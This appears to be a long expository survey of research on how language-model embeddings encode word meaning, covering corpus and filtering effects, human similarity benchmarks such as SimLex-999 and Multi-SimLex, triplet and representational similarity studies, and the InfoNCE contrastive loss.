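The difference between the vectors of two opposites can serve as a scale for other words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 such scales from the input tables of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They then computed the cosine between the resulting direction and the vectors of 301 words, and compared the results with ratings of those words by 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from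 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Training on text therefore records which end of a scale a word belongs to, even where it leaves the two ends close together.

The 28 directions are far from independent. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings on many scales largely reduce to three: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. For instance, people tend to rate the same things as both soft and kind. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the few combined directions that account for most of the variation. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first was clearly good versus bad in all three models, and the third was roughly activity. The second matched the human pattern less well, because it ran from words like "plain" to words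 like "spicy" rather than from weak to strong.

Because of these overlaps, moving a word along one direction also moves it along others. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's vector along one direction by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and tested which of two opposites the model associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a step of 0.35 along one moves the word 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1, along the other. The side effects on the models' answers grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, the average side effect was 10 percentage points in the smallest model and less in the larger ones.

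One could try to prevent this by transforming the vectors so that the directions no longer overlap. When Kozlowski and colleagues did so, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%, because the overlap between "beautiful" and "kind" is part of what makes the vectors resemble human judgement. The ratings in this study came from Americans. The researchers also dropped some scales, including liberal–conservative, because the ratings varied too much to use, so the good match holds for scales on which people more or less agree.

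### Different text, different distances

If distances come from counts, a different collection of text should produce different distances. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Context Matters* by training word2vec separately on Wikipedia articles about nature, with about 70 million words, and about transport, with about 50 million. They then asked each online participant to rate the similarity of either all 45 pairs among ten animals or all 45 pairs among ten vehicles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how well the cosines from each body of text correlated with the average ratings. The last two rows before the mixtures replace word2vec with GloVe, which fits vectors to co-occurrence counts, and BERT, an early transformer model.

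| Training text | Words | Animals | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature articles | 70 million | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transport articles | 50 million | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Random part of Wikipedia | 60 million | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| All of Wikipedia | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Web pages (GloVe) | 42 billion | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia and books (BERT) | 3 billion | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Nature and transport, half each | 60 million | 0.35 | 0.61 |
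| All nature and transport articles | 120 million | 0.53 | 0.64 |

For animals, word vectors trained on 70 million words about nature matched people's similarity judgments far better than vectors trained on 42 billion words from the web. Adding the transport articles to the nature articles made the match worse. Iordan and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge similarity with a particular context in mind. Someone comparing a bear with a bull among other animals will think of two large beasts, but on a stock exchange "bear" and "bull" stand for falling and rising prices. Training on text from both settings gives each word a single vector that averages its uses.

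The effect is much weaker for vehicles, where the nature articles still reached 0.58. Iordan and colleagues suggest that animal names may have more additional meanings than vehicle names, which would give specialised text more to filter out. With only ten items in each category, a few words like "bear" could account for much of the gap. The researchers also removed participants whose ratings agreed poorly with the others', so the target ratings left out some of the disagreement between people.

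The vectors from general text still held information about animals. In another experiment, Iordan and colleagues drew lines through these vectors for twelve features, such as a size line from "rat" and "rabbit" to "elephant" and "giraffe". They fitted a weight for each feature to some of the human ratings and predicted the rest. This significantly improved the fit of the general vectors, though vectors from specialised text still fit better. Much of the error therefore came from the weighting of features, which the mixture of text had set independently of the question people were answering.

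BERT may fall between the general and the specialised vectors because it uses context, but Iordan and colleagues compared single words. In a current model, surrounding text about animals would change the internal states but not the input embedding table.

### Whose usage counts

The same averaging happens across groups of people. In India, "hotel" often means a restaurant. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 Indian uses of the word have "lunch" nearby, against 2 of every 1,000 American uses. In a corpus with nineteen American uses for every Indian one, the combined figure is 2.9 per 1,000, close to the American figure. Associations between occupations and gender enter word vectors in the same way.

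Proportions on the web are far more lopsided than nineteen to one. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled documents by language and region in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training models that together hold 30.9 billion documents. The largest group, British English, had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546. The labels come from web addresses and cover only a quarter of the documents. British English probably came first because many American sites use ".com" addresses, which give no country.

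Web texts in the same language can differ in subject matter from region to region. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of topics between regions using a distance that is 0 for identical mixes. It was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and 0.071 between Indian and American English, while two random halves of one region's documents typically differed by only 0.0005. It is much less certain which topics account for the differences, because the automatic topic labels matched the human consensus in 22% of the cases checked. Some of the differences may also reflect a handful of websites, since more than half of the documents came from a single site in a third of the language–region groups.

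Developers then discard most of what they collect. In the experiments of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a filter for English kept 28.2% of a pool of web text, and the procedure behind the widely used DCLM-Baseline dataset kept 2.1%. Many filters compare pages with other text. *AboutMe* (2024) describes filters that score a page by its similarity to a reference collection that developers consider high-quality. Others, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), keep pages that a small language model can predict easily, which are pages like the ones it was trained on. Developers choose the reference text once for billions of pages. That choice is a human-specified similarity, and the distances that a model later learns depend on it.

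*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on who loses from this. The researchers studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in twelve training collections. An automatic classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The researchers also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of texts that the classifier labelled as African American Language or as White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower scores and so were more likely to remove them.

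That result depends on a classifier that did badly when Deas and colleagues checked it. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of texts from C4, another web collection. They found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The filter experiment used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the filters may have been removing junk, as their developers intended. Two of the three filters that preferred the African American texts used Wikipedia as a reference, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

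The figures for C4's list of banned words are easier to interpret because they compare one collection before and after a single step. By Deas and colleagues' document counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language. Among the remaining texts that did contain features of the variety, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the style to sell something. About 12% of the labelled documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 will therefore learn the neighbours of many African American expressions more from songs and advertisements than from ordinary conversation.

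*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested rule-based and classifier-based filters meant to reduce harm and found that every one removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

None of this work measured how filtering changes the distances between words. The effect is inferred from the arithmetic of the counts and from experiments like the one with animals and vehicles, which make it plausible that filtering has a large effect on words that a group uses in its own way and a negligible effect on words that everybody uses alike. Developers might also be able to keep more varieties of a language with little loss in performance, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found training surprisingly resilient to text that filters would reject.

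### The same concepts in 81 languages

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) found large differences between languages in the distances between words. The pattern was the opposite of what one would expect if different text produces different distances, which is that the distances would vary most for culture. The researchers looked up the words for 196 basic concepts, such as body parts, animals, colours and numbers, in 81 languages. Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, turned each word into a vector. Within each language, the researchers ranked all pairs of concepts from closest to farthest. They then computed the rank correlation between every two languages and subtracted it from 1, so that 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones.

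| | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 196 concepts | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| Socio-cultural | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Nature and motion | 0.924 | 0.977 |

In both models, words with socio-cultural meanings corresponded better across languages than words for nature and motion. The result held when the researchers grouped the concepts differently. This may be surprising, since rivers and birds differ less from place to place than customs do. Wang and colleagues suggest that words for nature vary with local landscapes and needs, while number words and similar sets have a strong internal structure that recurs across languages.

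The "socio-cultural" group is broader than its label suggests, and includes numerals, colours, words for time and adjectives such as "long" and "sharp". The list of basic vocabulary doesn't include "justice" or "honour", so the results aren't evidence that languages agree about them. Even in this group, rankings became less alike as the geographic distance between two languages grew. In every group, they were less alike for less closely related languages.

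The overall value of 0.91 means a rank correlation of only 0.09 between two languages' rankings, which is better than chance but very weak. Speakers of different languages may organise the world differently, but poor vectors would have the same effect. Both models are several years old, Wang and colleagues gave them single words without a sentence, and the amount of training text differs greatly between languages. Wang and colleagues predict that people would show the same contrast between the two groups of concepts, but nobody has tested this by asking speakers to judge the same pairs.

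### Do default answers lean towards the United States?

An uneven mix of text might also affect what a model writes when the user doesn't mention any culture. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like…" with a metaphor from the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no culture specified. The topics were time, death, success, family and freedom, and the model gave 20 answers in English for each combination of topic and culture. An embedding model turned the 600 answers into vectors. The researchers counted it as a lean towards the United States if the answers with no culture specified were closer on average to the American answers than to those for another country.

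Five concepts and four other countries gave 20 comparisons. The default was significantly closer to the American answers in six: time against India and Brazil, death against China, India and Brazil, and freedom against India. It was significantly closer to the other country's answers in two, Japan for success and Brazil for freedom. The remaining twelve, including all four for family, showed no significant difference. The default therefore leaned American on some subjects but not in general. Three of the eight significant results only just passed the usual threshold, which is weak evidence among 20 tests.

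The results for death, which are the clearest, also have another possible explanation. When asked for an Indian metaphor, the model compared death to a breaking clay pot, an image from Hindu philosophy, in 17 of 20 answers. For China, it nearly always described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The default and American answers were more varied. Answers that repeat one stock image will be far from a varied set, whatever culture the varied set resembles, so the distance may reflect how narrow the model's range of Indian metaphors is more than how American its default answers are. Chang and colleagues suspect that dominant patterns in the training data cause the lean toward American answers, but they tested only one model, and its training text is not public. The embedding model used to measure the distances may also be biased.

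## How human similarity judgements are collected and how well models match them

Researchers check a model's distances against scores from people, and those scores depend heavily on what the raters are asked. For years the usual benchmark was WordSim-353, a set of 353 English word pairs published by Lev Finkelstein and colleagues in 2001. Raters gave each pair a "similarity score" from 0 to 10, but the guidelines described 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". The pair "clothes" and "closet" therefore got 8.00, because clothes and closets are closely related even though they are not similar.

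### Relatedness or likeness

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) designed *SimLex-999* to measure likeness alone. They explained likeness to raters through examples rather than a definition. They showed synonyms such as cup/mug and near-synonyms such as alligator/crocodile, then car/tyre, car/motorway and car/crash as pairs that are related but name different kinds of thing. They also reminded raters that "things that are related are not necessarily similar". Raters moved a slider from 0 to 6, and the published scores run from 0 to 10. "Clothes" and "closet" scored 1.96. "Coast" and "shore", which are both related and alike, scored 9.00, almost the same as their 9.10 in WordSim-353.

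The choice of pairs matters as much as the wording. In some older collections, the pairs with low scores were unrelated, so a model could do well just by measuring association. Hill and colleagues took 900 of their 999 pairs from a database of free associations, in which people had written down the first related word that a cue brought to mind. They made the other 99 by pairing words at random. For some pairs, the table compares the strength of association, rescaled from 0 to 10, with the similarity score.

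| Pair | Association | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| student / pupil | 6.80 | 9.40 |
| attention / awareness | 0.10 | 8.73 |
| leave / enter | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| smart / dumb | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| dirty / narrow | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The instructions changed the answers. Hill and colleagues asked 100 more people to rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, and the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Other researchers had already sorted some of the WordSim pairs by hand into similar pairs and merely related ones. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for the similar pairs, but only at 0.38 for the related pairs.

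Five hundred native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, produced the SimLex scores. Each rated 119 word pairs in 8 to 21 minutes, and about 50 people rated each pair. They agreed moderately well. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353. They agreed most about adjectives, possibly because many adjectives, such as "freezing" and "warm", lie on a single obvious scale.

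The word vectors of the time did much worse on SimLex-999 than on WordSim-353. Across the models that Hill and colleagues tested, the correlation with the SimLex scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.41. Every neural model they checked did even worse on the third of pairs with the strongest associations, which suggests that the models gave high similarity scores to words that were merely associated. The results also weaken the rule of thumb that counting only the words closest to a given word in the text favours similarity over relatedness. Narrowing the context window from ten words to two barely helped word2vec overall and made an older count-based method slightly worse, though it did help with adjectives and verbs.

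### Interchangeable words

Ratings of opposites depend on the wording of the instructions even more than ratings of related words do, so two groups of raters can score the same pair differently without either being wrong. The WordSim instructions were to treat antonyms as similar, while the SimLex instructions presented similarity as closeness to synonymy, which puts "smart" and "dumb" near the bottom of the scale.

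Kliegr and Zamazal (2018), in *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, had people rescore the WordSim-353 pairs under three sets of guidelines: the original, one that listed the relations that count as similarity, and one that asked how interchangeable the two words are. The interchangeability guidelines make opposites similar, and the paper that describes the data is titled *Antonyms are similar*. They also collected Czech scores for the SimLex-999 pairs under the SimLex, WordSim and interchangeability guidelines, so readers can compare how the guidelines affect scores for the same words.

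"Interchangeable" can mean that swapping two words leaves a sensible sentence, or that it leaves the meaning unchanged. Opposites score high under the first definition and low under the second. A model whose vectors put "hot" beside "cold" can therefore look accurate or badly wrong depending on which guidelines the raters received.

### The same pairs in other languages

Leviant and Reichart (2015), in *Separated by an Un-common Language*, translated both English sets and the guidelines into German, Italian and Russian. They had 13 fluent speakers score each pair in each of the four languages. They measured agreement by averaging scores within small groups of raters and correlating the averages between groups.

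| | Two groups, same language | Two groups, different languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WordSim-353 (relatedness) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| SimLex-999 (likeness) | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.73 |

Some of the gap must come from translation. English "plane" can mean an aircraft or a flat surface, and the translators knew of no single German, Italian or Russian word that covers both. Two translators working independently chose different words 8% to 20% of the time. Leviant and Reichart can show that the language of the question changes the scores, but they can't show how much of the change comes from people thinking differently about the same things.

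Leviant and Reichart also trained word vectors on Wikipedia in each language. For relatedness, each model usually best matched the judgements of people who spoke its training language. For likeness, every model best matched the German judgements, including the models trained on English, Italian or Russian. The English word2vec vectors correlated at 0.35 with the German scores and 0.27 with the English ones. Leviant and Reichart had no explanation for this, but it shows that a higher score against a group's judgements is poor evidence that a model learned from that group's text.

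The largest effort of this kind is *Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Baker and colleagues, 2020), which has 1,888 pairs in each of 12 languages, from Mandarin and Spanish to Welsh and Kiswahili. At least ten native speakers scored every pair in their language from 0 to 6. Agreement between two raters averaged 0.53 in Russian, the lowest, and 0.73 in Yue Chinese, the highest, with English at 0.70. The averages for some pairs were nearly the same everywhere, while others differed widely:

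| English pair | English | Spanish | Kiswahili | Welsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| book / literature | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| woman / wife | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| sunset / evening | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| large / big | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| bank / seat | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The last row is due to Spanish "banco", which means both a bank and a bench, and a bench is a seat. For "large" and "big", Vulić and colleagues suspect that the other languages have no equally close pair of words, so the translators had to use a looser one. The figures for "woman" and "wife" could reflect culture or translation, and we can't tell which from the scores.

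Despite these differences, the scores in any two of the 12 languages had a correlation above 0.6, whereas the distances between concepts in mBERT and XLM-R-large barely matched from one language to another. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Multi-SimLex contains many synonyms and many plainly unrelated pairs, which are easy to rank, and because all its pairs were originally in English. Still, the contrast makes it more likely that poor vectors largely caused the weak match in the models.

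### Naming the respect of comparison

Telling people to rate likeness still leaves them to decide in what respect. *C-STS* (2023), short for conditional semantic textual similarity, describes the problem for pairs of sentences with a formula:

score = w₁ × sim₁ + w₂ × sim₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1

Each sim is the similarity of the two sentences in one respect, and each w is the importance the rater gives that respect. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, raters might all score "A red car waits outside the school" and "A red bus waits outside the school" 5 for similarity in vehicle colour and 1 for similarity in passenger capacity. A rater who weights the two equally gives an overall score of 3, while one who gives colour a weight of 0.8 and capacity 0.2 gives 4.2. Their overall scores differ by 1.2 points even though they agree on both similarities, and someone who sees only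 the overall scores can't tell why.

*C-STS* addresses this by stating one condition in words, such as "the colour of the vehicle", and asking how similar two texts are in that respect only. Goodman thought that specifying the respect would make the word "similar" superfluous, and the task in this example does come close to asking whether the two vehicles have the same colour.

Sentence similarity under a stated condition has proved hard to annotate well. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, reannotated the validation part of the dataset and found discrepancies in 55% of the items. They attribute these to errors in the original labels, badly defined conditions and an unclear definition of the task. For example, the condition "the colour of the vehicle" gives a rater nothing to compare if one of the sentences mentions no colour.

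Tu and colleagues propose turning the condition into a question, having a language model answer it for each sentence in the pair, and comparing the two answers to judge whether the human label is plausible. Their automatic check finds wrong labels with an F1 score above 80%, where 100% would mean catching every error with no false alarms. This may well improve the data, but the labels then depend partly on a model's answers, which makes them less useful as an independent test of models.

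Conditions also require sentence vectors that change with the condition, because one fixed vector per sentence gives each pair the same cosine under every condition. *CASE* (2025) makes a vector for the condition in the context of the sentence and then subtracts the condition's own vector, so two sentences can be close under one condition and far apart under another. All of this work has used English data. Scores shift considerably between languages even for single words, so conditions that raters find clear in English may not be clear in other languages.

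### Cat, rat, meow

Another weakness of numerical scores is that people use scales differently. Thirty-two of the 500 SimLex raters scored the same 20 test pairs more than a point above or below the general average, so Hill and colleagues shifted those raters' scores to compensate. Triplet tasks like the one Marti and colleagues used avoid this problem because participants don't have to give a number.

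Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Cat, Rat, Meow* to compare people with 32 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The human answers came from an existing dataset of 2,555 triplets judged by 1,322 raters, with at least 17 answers per triplet. Linhardt and colleagues dropped the ties and used the majority vote on the remaining 2,539 triplets as the human choice. For each model, they extracted a vector for each word at every layer and subtracted that layer's average vector. The model's choice was the word whose vector had the higher cosine with that of the anchor, the word the other two are compared with. A model's accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human majority, measured at the model's best layer.

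Human raters agreed with the majority vote 82% of the time on average. Several models matched that figure, and a model's size made little difference to how well its vectors matched human judgements. The best model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) was the 450-million-parameter version of OpenELM, at 82%. A baseline built from human ratings of how strongly words involve the senses and bodily action scored 74%.

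| Model | Vectors before instruction tuning | Vectors after | Written answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Instruction tuning produced gains of 0.11 to 0.19 in the Qwen and Minitron families, smaller gains in Gemma, and almost none in Llama. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the tuned models received each word inside a chat template, which gave them extra text to work with, while the others received only the word.

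The last column shows how the tuned models did when Linhardt and colleagues asked them which word was closer in meaning. The smallest models did no better than chance, although their vectors agreed with people about 80% of the time. The larger ones answered about as well as their vectors would predict. A small model can therefore encode similarities that match human judgement without using them in its answers.

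The title of Linhardt and colleagues' paper comes from a triplet in which people and models chose whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat". Most people chose "meow", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat". People also matched "dryer" with "lint" and "surfboard" with "pier", while the models preferred "dishwasher" and "toothbrush". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association where models judge by type, but they warn that a few selected examples can't establish this.

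By the SimLex instructions, the models were right to choose "rat" over "meow" as closer to "cat". Rats and cats are both small mammals, while a meow is a sound, and SimLex raters learned to give low scores to pairs like cat/meow. People in the triplet experiment had no such guidance, so they could decide for themselves what "closer in meaning" meant, and most chose association. The disagreement may be due more to the wording of the question than to what the people or the models know. The result also differs from that of Hill and colleagues, whose models leaned too far towards association, although those models were older and were tested on different words.

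Linhardt and colleagues then checked whether a model's distances also reflect how divided people are. For each triplet, they divided the smaller of the model's two cosine distances from the anchor by the larger and subtracted the result from 1. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give a score of 0.75, a clear preference, while 0.50 and 0.55 give 0.09, which is near indifference. If the distances reflected human disagreement, the score would be high where people nearly all agreed and low where they were split. The correlation between the score and human agreement stayed below 0.4 in every case, so the score accounted for less than 16% of the variation in agreement. Even when a model chooses the same word as most people, then, its distances don't reliably indicate how many people disagreed. Larger models did no better.

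### Does size help?

Another triplet study covers more models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, put about 35,000 triplet questions about 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", to each of 77 open models with up to 42 billion parameters. From each model's answers they built a map in which objects that it often judged similar lie close together. They compared this with a map built from the judgements of 12,340 people. To do so, they rotated, shifted and rescaled one map to fit the other as closely as possible, and then calculated

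R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points) / (total squared spread of the human map)

A value of 1 means a perfect fit. Instruction-tuned models fitted significantly better, in line with the results for Qwen and Minitron. The number of parameters had only a limited influence, though the features that predicted a good fit included the width of a model's layers, which tends to grow with its size. The comparison between people and models is inexact because people picked the odd one out from pictures, while the models read names and picked the closer match.

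Two studies from 2026 use representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of distances among items instead of comparing the items one by one. The method lists the distance between every pair of items for people, makes the same list for a model, and correlates the two lists. This can reveal differences that a direct comparison of ratings would miss. Suppose people and a model rate how sarcastic four sentences are:

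| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Model | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

People and the model put the four sentences in the same order, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.85. But people group A with B and C with D, while the model puts B closest to C. The distances for the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD are 1, 8, 9, 7, 8 and 1 for people, and 4, 5, 9, 1, 5 and 4 for the model. These distances have a correlation of only 0.37.

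Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, found a gap of this kind for idioms, sarcasm, slang and other kinds of sentence. They had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or concerning. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the type of sentence, and its distances between sentences correlated with theirs at about 0.5 to 0.85. A small Llama model did much worse on distances, with a correlation of almost zero for sarcastic sentences. Within Google's Gemma family, the distances from a model with 31 billion parameters did not match the students' noticeably better than those from one with 9 billion.

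The size of GPT-4's shortfall depends on how well people match each other. Bollepally and colleagues split the students into two groups and correlated the groups' distances, but the paper gives this baseline as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4 falls clearly short on every type of sentence if the higher figures are correct, but if the lower ones are, its best results match the students' distances as well as a second group of students would.

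In Hong, Shao and Feng's (2026) *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, twenty Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words for ten properties, including emotion, space, animacy and how social a word is. The researchers then measured the distances between the properties to see, for example, whether words that people rate as emotional are also rated as social. The later and larger models came closer to the human pattern, but scale accounted for only 16% of the variation in the match. The researchers ranked the models by outside estimates of their size because OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

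As models grew, their ratings moved closer to human ratings for eight of the ten properties, but emotion and animacy showed no significant trend. Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well the ratings predicted the match between the storyteller's activity and the listeners'. In this test too, models and people differed most on animacy, emotion and how social a word is. Hong and colleagues suspect that text is a weaker guide to properties that people learn through feelings and dealing with others.

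The two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. One compares distances between sentences within a family of open models, and the other compares distances between ten properties across several generations of mostly OpenAI models, which differ in much more than size. Together with the triplet results, they suggest that size alone has little effect on how well models match human judgements. The effects of better data and more instruction tuning remain unclear.

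### Current frontier models

The newest models in these comparisons with people are GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4. There is evidence that closeness of meaning affects the choices of more recent models, but not yet that they judge closeness as people do. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, two each from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Their experiment adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people often gave a plainly wrong answer after hearing others give it.

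Each model first filled the blank in a sentence such as "the surgeon remained ______ throughout the long operation" 100 times. The researchers then asked it to choose between the word it had used most often and a word it had never used. They asked 100 times without further information and 100 times after reporting that up to ten other participants had all chosen the unused word. With ten participants, the share of answers choosing the unused word rose by 30 percentage points if it was near in meaning to the most used word, by 24 if it was moderately near, and not at all if it was far. The difference between near and moderately near words was not statistically significant.

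In all six models, distance in meaning limited how far the model would move under pressure. But another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, produced the near, medium and far words, and no human rater checked its labels. The six models may match those labels because all seven learned from similar text. Testing whether they also match human judgements would require human ratings of the same words.

### What an average leaves out

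Nearly every figure above compares a model with an average or majority human judgement. The people who built the datasets calculated these after removing some of the disagreement. Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters, only six for failing a check question and most of the others for agreeing too little with everyone else. Leviant and Reichart dropped raters whose average score was far from the others'. Vulić and colleagues asked raters to reconsider any score at least 1.5 points from the others' mean, then cut the number of raters from 145 to 125 by removing the least typical.

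Published agreement figures describe only the raters who remain after those who disagree with the rest are removed. Some of the removed raters were surely careless, and random answers are worth removing. But this filtering doesn't distinguish careless raters from those who consistently score relatedness instead of similarity, or who use a word in a regional sense. Marti and colleagues' experiment on animals and politicians found that people with unusual judgements often share them with others, so it is risky to treat all disagreement as error.

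Averaging also changes what it means for a model to match human performance. If any two raters have a correlation of r, a single rater's correlation with the average of k others is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the English part of Multi-SimLex, r is 0.70 and each of the 13 raters is compared with the average of the other 12, so the formula gives 0.82. The measured value is 0.79. The average is easier to match than another individual's ratings because individual differences partly cancel out, so the higher value doesn't mean that individual raters agree more with each other.

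The choice of human baseline can decide whether a model appears to beat people. One system that Hill and colleagues discuss had a correlation of 0.71 with the average WordSim-353 scores. That is well above the 0.61 between two individual raters, but below the 0.76 between one rater and the average of the others. The model's score is also a correlation with an average, so the fair comparison is with 0.76, and by that measure the model does worse than people.

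A mean rating in the middle of the scale is especially hard to interpret. Vulić and colleagues looked for word pairs on which all raters in English, Spanish, Kiswahili and Welsh agreed to within a point. They found many that everyone considered very similar, such as "quick" and "rapid", but none that everyone placed between 1 and 4. Leviant and Reichart also found that agreement was weakest in the middle of the rankings. A model gets full credit for giving a pair a middling cosine that matches its mean rating, even though that mean may only be a compromise between raters who disagreed.

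Majority votes in triplet tasks lose even more information, because a split of 9 to 8 counts the same as 17 to 0. They also raise the human baseline, since each rater's own vote helps to make the majority. If 17 people all chose at random, they would agree with their own majority about 60% of the time, while a model choosing at random would agree with it only half the time. A model and the average person can also both score 0.82 without making similar choices. People usually disagree with the majority where opinion is divided, but the models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* sometimes did so where people were almost unanimous.

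With 17 or more answers for each triplet, the same data could also test whether a model predicts how people's answers split, not just which answer is most common. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou show how to get a comparable spread from a model by asking it the same question 100 times. A good match would still need careful interpretation, because variation between one model's answers differs from disagreement between people who each hold a steady view.

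## How judged pairs are used to train embeddings

Developers use similarity judgements to set a model's distances as well as to test them. The usual method is contrastive training, which needs only a decision that one text should be closer than another, not a score for each pair. Each training example has an anchor (such as a search query), a positive that should end up close to it, and one or more negatives that should end up farther away.

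### The InfoNCE loss

Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss for text embeddings is InfoNCE, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write as

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, y⁻)/τ)) ]

Here x is the anchor, y⁺ the positive and y⁻ a negative, and the sum runs over all the negatives. The function s is usually cosine similarity, and τ, the temperature, is a number greater than zero. The fraction in square brackets is a softmax, like the one that gives the next token's probability, and it gives the probability that the model picks the positive over all the negatives.

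Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.80 with the positive and 0.75 with a single negative, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing by the temperature gives 16 and 15, so the positive gets a probability of e^16 / (e^16 + e^15), or about 0.73. If training lowers the negative's cosine to 0.40, the two numbers become 16 and 8, and the probability rises to 0.9997.

| Cosine with the negative | Probability of the positive, τ = 0.05 | Probability of the positive, τ = 0.5 |
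| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.9997 | 0.69 |

The push on a negative is proportional to its probability. At a temperature of 0.05, the push is about 800 times weaker at a cosine of 0.40 than at 0.75, so a negative that is clearly farther away than the positive has almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 0.5, the push is only about a third weaker. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives that the model still scores close to the positive.

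The loss depends only on the gap between the two cosines, so raising both by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The labels therefore specify which text should be closer, but not what any particular cosine should be. This may be one reason the average cosine differs so much between embedding models.

Most negatives come from the training batch itself, so nobody has to collect them separately. If a batch has 64 pairs, each anchor can use the positives of the other 63 as negatives, on the assumption that a text picked at random is unrelated. These negatives are usually easy to tell apart from the anchor's own positive. If all 63 have a cosine of 0.20 in the example above, the single negative at 0.75 adds about 950 times as much to the denominator as the 63 combined. Researchers call a close but wrong text like this a hard negative, and much of the work in building training data goes into finding or writing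 hard negatives.

### Who decides what counts as a positive

Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. If the two labels in the example were swapped, the same loss would pull the text at 0.75 closer and push the text at 0.80 away. Whoever labels the pairs therefore sets the standard of similarity, knowingly or not.

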